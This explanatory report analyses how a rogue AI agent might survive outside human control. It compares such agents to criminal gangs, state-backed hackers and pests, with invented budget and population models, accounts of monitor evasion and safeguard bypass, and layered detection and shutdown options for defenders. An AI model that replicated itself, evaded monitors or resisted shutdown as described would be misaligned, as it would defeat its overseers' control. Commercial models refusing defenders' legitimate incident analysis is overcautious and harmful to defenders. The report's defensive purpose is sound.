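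Scattered Spider attacked the casino companies MGM and Caesars in 2023. In July 2025 British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods. Late that month Mandiant said it had seen no new intrusions it could attribute directly to the group since the arrests. In August an American judge sentenced Noah Urban, a 20-year-old member from Florida, to ten years in prison. But the same month a new group appeared under a name that combined Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, so some of the people around these groups were evidently still free.

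Scattered Spider operated for about three years in countries whose police wanted to catch it. Hackers can therefore do a great deal of damage without a state's protection, though many of them don't last long. An agent running on a large cloud company's chips would be equally exposed, because the company could shut it down as soon as somebody found it. How long the agent lasted would depend mainly on how long it took somebody to find it.

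### Russian gangs and the limits of a safe haven

Russian-speaking ransomware gangs have usually had a safe haven without being on a government payroll. REvil, once one of the most prolific, lost its safe haven for a time. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that Russian authorities arrested 14 suspected members in January 2022, using information from the United States. The gang had already gone offline in October 2021, so the arrests did not cause its collapse.

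Russia invaded Ukraine the month after the arrests, and its cooperation with the United States later stalled. The charges over attacks on foreign companies went no further, and prosecutors concentrated on stolen bank card data. In October 2024 four members received sentences of four and a half to six years. According to *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (Stahie, 2025), four others received five years in June 2025, but the court released them at once because they had already spent three years in custody.

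In May 2024, an American court gave a much harsher sentence, 13 years, to Yaroslav Vasinsky, a Ukrainian who had carried out attacks with REvil's ransomware and whom police had caught in Poland. The charges were different, so the gap in sentences only roughly measures how much living in Russia protected the others.

Russian protection also depends on what the government wants. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025) describes a "managed market" in which the state shields useful ransomware groups and sacrifices criminals it can spare. Russian services enforce the law when hackers become "politically inconvenient or externally embarrassing", according to the firm's findings quoted in SecurityWeek. Russian police made several high-profile arrests after May 2024, when other countries began Operation Endgame, a campaign against ransomware gangs and their suppliers. Recorded Future thinks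 these arrests depart from Russia's earlier policy of almost never interfering.

Even this unreliable protection is valuable. According to Lawfare, few cybercriminals are likely to face justice while Russia remains a safe haven. Police disrupted Bumblebee, a program that installs other malware, in May 2024 and had to disrupt it again a year later.

A safe haven did not cover the gangs' costs, however. Conti's leaders were out of reach in 2022, but the gang still shut down within months once most of its victims refused to pay. A rogue agent could fail in the same way even if nobody found its machines.

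### North Korea's hackers

North Korea protects its hackers and expects them to bring in money. They stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, or 59% of all the cryptocurrency stolen that year, according to Chainalysis figures reported in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025). In October 2026 they took three times as much in a single attack, stealing more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor about two days after the attack, which *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe) dates to around 29 October.

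Within days of the theft, blockchain analysts said that companies had frozen about $3 billion of the stolen money. The hackers or their helpers moved funds through about 12,000 digital wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson, co-founder of the analysis firm Elliptic, thought this was probably ordinary automation supervised by people, and that no AI agent was involved. Two weeks after the theft, TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers* reported that the US Justice Department had a court order to freeze or seize $1.2 billion, but that most of the money was still unaccounted for.

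TraderTraitor leaves much of the laundering to others. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig that the group immediately passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of the money being frozen. Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* attributes the hackers' reliance on outsiders partly to their limited access to the global financial system. The hackers have typically taken about 45 days to launder the proceeds of a major theft.

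A rogue agent might hire the same launderers that North Korea uses. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, far more than North Korea stole that year, so they must have many other customers. But launderers might be more willing to cheat an agent than a government, because an agent would have little recourse if they kept its money. BlackCat's administrators reportedly kept an affiliate's share of a ransom.

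North Korea's main contribution may be the time it has given its hackers to improve. They have attacked cryptocurrency platforms for nearly a decade without fear of arrest at home. According to Chainalysis, the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. The Binance theft may account for much of that increase, and higher cryptocurrency prices may also have contributed.

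### How many losses could an agent afford?

A simple budget with invented numbers illustrates how much a sponsor's money could matter.

Suppose that an agent runs on 1,000 accounts with cloud companies. Each account that survives the month earns a surplus *p* after its running costs. Defenders shut down a fraction *s* of the accounts every month, and replacing one costs *k*. For each account the agent started with, it earns (1 − *s*)*p* on average and spends *sk* on replacements. It can maintain its numbers if:

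(1 − *s*)*p* ≥ *sk*

Solving for *s* gives the highest loss rate the agent can afford, which is *p*/(*p* + *k*). If *p* is $500 and *k* is $2,000, that rate is 20%. The 800 surviving accounts then earn $400,000, exactly enough to replace the 200 that defenders shut down.

Now suppose a sponsor pays $1,500 a month for every account the agent had at the start of the month, including those it then loses. The break-even rate becomes (500 + 1,500)/2,500, or 80%. The table shows how many accounts the agent would have after one month if it spent all its money on new ones.

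| Accounts shut down in the month | Without a sponsor | With a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,125 | 1,875 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| 30% | 875 | 1,625 |
| 80% | 250 | 1,000 |

At a steady loss rate of 30%, an agent without a sponsor would lose half its accounts in about five months. Many spying groups earn nothing, so a sponsor matters even more to them. With *p* at zero, such a group could not replace any accounts from its own income, but the same subsidy would let it withstand losses of 75% a month.

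The model assumes a steady loss rate, but defenders who learn to recognise one account may be able to shut down hundreds at once, particularly if every copy of the agent makes the same mistake. An agent that lost 90% of its accounts in one month would have 125 after spending its income on replacements. Even if losses then stayed at 10% a month, it would need about a year and a half to get back to 1,000. The model also keeps *k* constant, although replacements would probably cost more as the agent used up the easiest accounts to obtain. It also ignores the fact that an agent with too few machines to hold its own AI model could not run at all.

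The agent could replace a sponsor's subsidy with savings from one large theft. At a loss rate of 30%, it would need another $250,000 a month to keep all 1,000 accounts. A theft of $185 million, the average loss per attack in 2026, would cover that for about 60 years if the agent could spend it all. Its survival would then depend less on income than on finding suppliers willing to take its money and opening new accounts as fast as defenders closed the old ones.

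### Could the agent keep improving?

A government can train new hackers and recruit people who know the latest methods. An AI agent keeps the same weights unless it can download, steal or train better ones. It could still improve somewhat by keeping notes and building tools, as the agents that attacked Taiwan did when they searched for new techniques. But it would face defenders whose models get better every few months.

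The easiest upgrade would be an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts these six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, as of October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate:

| Model | Released | Score on Epoch's cybersecurity index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model | August 2026 | 160 |
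| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the leaders | Later in 2026 | 171 |

Some of these scores come from only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI used its own tests, so Epoch's larger figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has grown again.

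If open-weight models stayed six to seven months behind the best models, an agent that escaped with the best model would be ahead of every open-weight model for about half a year. After that, it could do better by switching to a newer open-weight model. After a year, an agent that kept its original weights would be a year behind its most advanced opponents, while one that kept switching would stay about half a year behind. This assumes that companies keep releasing their best open models.

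Being half a year behind may not matter much against ordinary targets. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues tested Firefox attacks that used the same model, and those attacks support the finding about its abilities.

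Switching to a new model would be risky for an agent that cared about its goals, because the new model might not share them. A government has a similar problem with recruits, but it can pay them and punish disloyalty. The agent would have to rely on instructions or extra training, and its successor might still use the agent's machines for something else.

The agent could also try to improve its own weights. Training a leading model from scratch takes the resources of a large AI company, but further training of an existing model can achieve a lot. Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3* attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting flaws. Such training might also change the agent's goals, and it takes resources. Z.ai had a company's staff and chips, whereas a rogue agent would have to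 divert chips it needed to keep running. This resource limit would weaken if researchers found a way for models to learn continually from their own work, since the agent might then improve without a separate training effort.

### Could an agent find a state to protect it?

A rogue agent might eventually gain state backing. A weak government, a militia or a few corrupt officials could shelter its machines in return for money. Scam centres in Myanmar already pay local militias for protection. A pariah state such as North Korea, which already depends on stolen cryptocurrency, might also be interested in such a deal. It could offer equipment, legal cover and perhaps some military protection against foreign attempts to destroy the machines.

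The agent would need much more than hacking skill to get such a deal. It would have to reach agreement with several people who wanted different things, which experienced diplomats often fail to do. Most governments would be extremely wary of an AI that nobody controlled, so the agent might have to pass as a human gang or find people to represent it. It would also have to offer enough to outweigh the risk of threats from other countries that wanted the agent shut down.

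The agent would then have to stop its host from taking control of it. A host with physical access to the machines could copy the weights and try to make the copies obey it. If this worked, the host would no longer need to bargain with the agent, which would have become a state's tool. China, Russia and the United States would probably prefer taking control to making a risky deal, so a weak or isolated state is a more plausible partner. Even with such a partner, the scenario is highly speculative.

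A deal with a host state might not last either. Russia arrested REvil members when that suited it, and a host state could likewise hand over an agent's machines. An agent with copies in other countries would survive this, but it would have to look for protection again.

### What would the agent gain?

An agent without a state would also avoid some of the costs and restrictions that come with one. It would not have to pay salaries or risk prison, and no government could order it to pause, as China's army reportedly ordered its hackers to do in 2013.

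A rogue agent would not have to consider diplomacy. Governments rarely do all the damage they could with their hackers, because other states might retaliate and the damage could spread to their own economies. A rogue agent would have no territory or economy to lose, so it might attack hospitals or power grids that a spy agency would leave alone. But it would still need electricity, working networks and cloud companies, and a destructive attack would give more people a reason to search for it. It might therefore hold back to protect itself. An agent that judged these risks poorly would probably not last as long, but it could do serious harm first.

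## Which model of a rogue AI should defenders plan with?

Defenders who find a rogue AI agent in their networks should treat it like a state-backed group. When they go after its computers and money, a better model is a criminal gang that no state protects. If some copies survive, the agent may become more like a pest that authorities have to keep removing indefinitely. No single model is enough, partly because an agent's copies can all share one flaw, as a worm's copies do.

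### Five models compared

Pest control is the least familiar of the five models. A city can keep its rat population tolerable through constant effort, though it doesn't expect to kill every rat.

| | Worm | Botnet with human operators | State-backed group | Unprotected criminal gang | Pest population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | None, unless a person edits it | Operators replace servers and code | Staff replace tools and sometimes methods | Members change methods until police catch them | Survivors of each control method multiply |
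| Funding | Needs none | Crime | Government budget | Crime | Lives on what it finds |
| Protection | None | Depends on where the operators live | Its own government | None | Hiding places |
| Speed | Spreads within hours | New servers in days, full recovery in weeks or months | Often back within weeks | Can break in within hours | Regrows steadily |
| Number of copies | Up to millions | Up to millions of machines, but few operators | Dozens to hundreds of people | A few people to dozens | As many as food and space allow |
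| Shared weaknesses | In every copy | In every infected machine, but not the operators | Some shared tools, but different people | Some shared tools, but different people | Some, though individuals vary |
| Restraint | Only what its author wrote in | Fear of arrest or lost profit | Orders and fear of retaliation | Fear of prison | None |

A rogue agent would not fully match any column. It could adapt like a state-backed group, but it would have a gang's money problems and no safe haven. It could make as many copies of itself as it had machines to run them, and those copies could share weaknesses, as a worm's copies do. The hardest row to predict is how much restraint it would show.

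The worm in the table follows a fixed script, but future worms may not. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. Either kind could find flaws in unfamiliar systems and stay in a network after defenders reacted. A victim might not be able to tell them apart, but police could arrest the person who released a worm.

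### Could authorities shut an agent down for good?

In November 2024 METR analysed "rogue replication", in which AI systems obtain and keep the resources to run independently of people, and avoid shutdown. It concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden clusters of computers.

The case for this view is that defenders have to find every cluster, because the agent can recover from any one they miss. People who find it plausible compare the agent to an insurgency with dozens or hundreds of separately secured cells. Governments have often failed to eliminate insurgencies completely, even with great effort. The agent's clusters could also be in many countries, so if police closed those in one country, the agent could rebuild from the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that nobody has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere.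 Copies that a company believes it has retired could therefore keep running without oversight.

An agent that nobody can fully shut down might still be unable to do much damage. It could also have more trouble getting chips as their owners guarded them more carefully.

METR's later work is mostly about whether agents could reach this position. In November 2025, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that agents were unlikely to reach it in the next six months. The model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours 42 minutes. METR's worst-case projection of that task length for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it thought even 20 hours would fall short of what rogue replication required. Agents at the time could still make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would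 need to be much more reliable than one taking a test.

Those six months are over. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), published in June, describes agents completing software projects that take experts days or weeks, at least where progress is easy to check. The agents were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary, all of which an agent in hiding would need. METR expected rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the attack's investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning and might be the last.

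METR therefore seems more worried than it was in late 2025, but its 2026 assessments concern agents inside AI companies, which can monitor their own machines and read the agents' reasoning. In one exercise, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Nobody would read the notes of an agent in a hidden cluster, so METR's finding that companies could shut down a rogue deployment does not contradict its 2024 conclusion, which remains untested.

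### The case for a stable population

Ee and colleagues agree that a widely distributed agent would be extremely hard to eliminate. But they think authorities could limit its numbers through continuous pressure, much as police do with cybercriminals. The agents would then be the "roaches of the internet", a nuisance that overran unprotected computers but could not spread much further.

This conclusion is compatible with METR's unless the clusters are so well hidden that authorities can close very few of them. METR asked whether authorities could close every hidden cluster, while Ee and colleagues ask whether they could close enough to stop the total from growing.

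According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent has to create copies faster than defenders take them down to survive. If both rates stayed constant, the number of copies would either grow without limit or fall to zero. It would settle at a steady level only if something, such as a shortage of machines, slowed its growth as it got larger.

A standard model from ecology shows how this could work, here with invented numbers. Suppose that there are *K* = 1,000 poorly guarded clusters, each able to run one copy. While nearly all the clusters are free, each copy sets up *r* = 0.5 new copies a month, and this rate falls in proportion as the clusters fill up. Defenders remove a fraction *d* = 0.3 of the copies each month. The population settles at:

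*N* = *K*(1 − *d*/*r*) = 400

At that point 60% of the clusters are free, so each copy sets up 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 new ones a month, which exactly replaces those that defenders remove.

| Change | Copies once numbers settle |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Defenders remove 40% a month | 200 |
| Owners secure half the clusters | 200 |
| Defenders remove 50% a month | 0 |
| The agent doubles the rate at which it spreads | 700 |

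In this model, defenders can halve the agent's population either by removing copies faster or by securing machines. Securing machines would probably also slow the agent's spread, so the model may understate how much it helps. If defenders reduced their efforts because the population looked small, it would grow back.

Ee and colleagues name two developments that could upset the balance. First, models might become able to learn continually from their own work, which might let a rogue agent spread faster and then use its new resources to improve further. Defenders could use the same method, and AI companies have more chips and no need to hide, but safety testing might delay them. Second, a weak or hostile state might protect rogue agents, which would lower the removal rate.

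If copies of an agent cooperate and do much better in large groups, a small population might die out while a larger one grew rapidly. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes such a population threshold. If one exists, defenders would gain much more from acting early than the simple model suggests.

The agents might also never establish a population. Ee and colleagues note that too few machines may be available, or that other agents could take them first. A rogue agent's goals could drift over time, which might make it more or less dangerous.

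### Features that no group of people has

The first is that every copy of an agent can have the same flaw, and METR's argument depends heavily on whether this happens. Suppose an agent has 100 hidden clusters and authorities have a 90% chance of finding each one within a year. If finding one cluster doesn't affect the chance of finding another, at least one is almost certain to survive (99.997%). But if the clusters all share the same flaw, so that authorities find either all of them or none, the chance that any survive is only 10%. An agent would be hard to eliminate if its clusters failed for different reasons, but that is less likely for copies of one model than for separate cells of people.

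Defenders could try to exploit a shared flaw by planting text or data that makes the AI malfunction. Ee and colleagues call this a "speculative moonshot". Finding such an input usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts with feedback from the target, but a defender might have only brief contact with an unknown agent. Defenders would also have to guess where the agent would go and leave the input in its path. Their chances are better if the agent runs on an open-weight model, because they can test inputs on their own copy. A company whose model had escaped could do the same.

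Second, the agent depends on a very large file and on scarce chips. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, so the agent is harder to move than a hacker, who can leave the country with a laptop. Data centres can limit how much data leaves them, and Ee and colleagues say this could stretch a theft from days to months. By then the stolen model might be out of date. Once the agent is outside, police can raid the site that houses its chips. This weakness will shrink if capable models get smaller or powerful chips become common. An agent might also leave smaller programs on ordinary computers to do simple work, and removing them would not stop the main model.

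Third, a copy restored from backup has all the skills of the one it replaces, so an agent that loses 99 of its 100 copies can start again as soon as it has machines to run on. It may lose recent notes, and the passwords in an old backup may no longer work. Restoring a backup would also undo any drift in the agent's goals. However, the restored copy would have the same flaw that let defenders detect the others, so they should keep whatever detection method worked the first time.

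Defenders should therefore judge a takedown by whether any copy of the weights survives on a machine that can run it, not by the share of copies removed.

### What each model tells defenders to do

If the adversary is a worm, defenders should patch the flaw it uses and block the traces it leaves. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) note that worms and botnets follow the same steps on every machine they infect, so a single patch or shared signature can stop all the attacks at once. An agent that chooses a new method at each step would be harder to stop. Patching would still remove its easiest options, but many organisations patch slowly. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of their critical flaws under active attack, while attackers took an average of five days to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw.

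Defenders who model a rogue AI on a state-backed group should try to recognise it by its behaviour, since methods are the hardest thing to replace on Bianco's Pyramid of Pain. They should also remove it everywhere at once, because closing one account alerts the intruder, which can then use its other ways in to prepare replacements. After the eviction, they should keep watching for the same behaviour, because state-backed groups usually come back.

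An AI agent could do a great deal of damage while defenders look for all of its ways in. Some of the agents that Unit 42 studied issued a command every second or two. Defenders may therefore have to cut off the most important systems immediately, even if this warns the agent, and search for its other access afterwards. They have more time to search first when the intruder is a spy who has been reading email for a year.

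Defenders who model a rogue AI agent as an unprotected gang focus more on what the agent needs to keep running. Ee and colleagues want cloud companies to check who is behind a customer's AI agent, because the main check today is often just a working payment method. Banks and exchanges could refuse accounts or large payments to unregistered agents. Small decentralised platforms might ignore such rules, but larger ones, which can handle more money, are more likely to comply.

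They also propose a graduated response to suspicious activity. A cloud company could first suspend login details or slow the chips down, then close the account, and cut the power at the site only if there was strong evidence of a major risk. Switching off a data centre would also hurt its other customers, possibly including hospitals. Under these measures, honest users would face more checks, and some would lose access by mistake. Police would need agreements with other countries in advance to act against clusters in several places at once.

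If the agent survives all this, the pest model implies that governments should fund a permanent effort and measure whether they remove copies faster than new ones appear. The model also gives them a reason to secure neglected machines that the agent has not reached yet.

At the start of an incident, defenders may not know which model applies. In a 2025 exercise, participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential* played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible, because the answer would shape the international response. Officials who blamed a foreign government might retaliate against a country whose help they needed to find the agents' computers. Defenders can begin by removing the intruder and protecting essential services, which make sense under any of the models.

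### Detection in layers

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose "detection-in-depth", which combines several ways of spotting AI attackers because none is likely to be enough alone. An attack may use several AI models, companies and platforms, so each organisation may see too little of it to detect it. One agent could also attack many industries at once, but most existing warning systems serve a single industry or country.

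A small improvement in detection can matter because defenders get many chances to notice a long attack. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion into a small, weakly defended network. If defenders had an independent 2% chance of noticing each step, an agent would finish unnoticed 52% of the time. At 5% per step, this falls to 19%. The benefit would be smaller if the same blind spot hid many of the steps.

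The proposal includes five mechanisms. The last column gives the main assumption behind each.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | AI agents dealing with power companies and other critical services carry a credential that software can verify | Most honest agents carry one, and rogue agents cannot easily steal one |
| Agent honeypots | Decoy systems attract AI attackers and record what they do | Agents cannot learn to recognise the decoys |
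| AI analysis of alerts | AI filters and ranks warnings for human staff | The defenders' AI is affordable and attackers cannot fool it |
| A common alert standard | Companies that provide AI agents report threats in the same format | They report promptly, even when a report could expose them to a lawsuit |
| Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange | A global body combines signals from AI developers, cloud companies and others, and coordinates action | Competitors and governments are willing to share, and the agent uses services that can see it |

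Some early evidence supports using honeypots. Ee and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI attackers directed about 90% of their commands at decoys. Newer agents may be harder to fool, and a decoy that delays an agent will not necessarily stop it.

The exchange would be least effective against an agent that ran an open-weight model on its own machines, although a cloud company or electricity supplier might still notice the computers. Identifiers are also limited, because a rogue agent has no reason to register. They would mainly help by making unregistered traffic easier to spot, which works only if nearly everyone else registers.

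Many of these costs would fall on organisations that may never face a rogue agent, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues direct most of their 12 recommendations at governments, AI companies and research funders. They also call for better privacy technology, because a system that tracks AI agents could reveal a lot about the people using them. In May 2026, when Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote, researchers knew almost nothing about the traces such attackers leave, but Unit 42 and Google have since described some.

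### Drastic global options

If a rogue AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe, governments might consider measures that would be absurd against an ordinary hacking group. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, makes a preliminary assessment of three: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose options that one actor could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice.

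The first would use a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. Its electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics and power grids over a wide area, so it would threaten hospitals, water supplies and communications. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for the start of a war. The pulse might also fail to stop the agent, because some computers could be shielded or outside the affected area, and a single surviving copy of the weights could be enough for the agent to return.

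A global internet shutdown would be meant to cut the copies off from one another and from new victims. A government could press the largest network operators to stop telling other networks how to reach much of the internet. Ee and colleagues doubt that one government could do this alone, because the internet is highly decentralised and companies in many countries would have to cooperate. The agent might find other routes while the government and companies negotiated. Banks, emergency services and defenders also depend on the internet. Copies that already had electricity and chips could keep running offline and reconnect when service returned, so a shutdown would need to give people time to find them.

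The third option is to send specialised AI against the rogue AI, for example to find and disable its copies. This would do less harm to everyone else if it worked. But the hunting program would have to enter other people's computers and distinguish the rogue agent from legitimate software. It would also have to remain under its owners' control, or governments could create a second agent that nobody could stop.

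The Hugging Face attack provides mixed evidence on whether AI can defend against AI, although *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) argues that the defense proved inadequate. AI helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, but commercial models then refused to help analyze it, and OpenAI was not running its monitoring system on the tests involved. Defenders can fix both problems before the next incident by arranging access to models that will help them and keeping their monitoring on.
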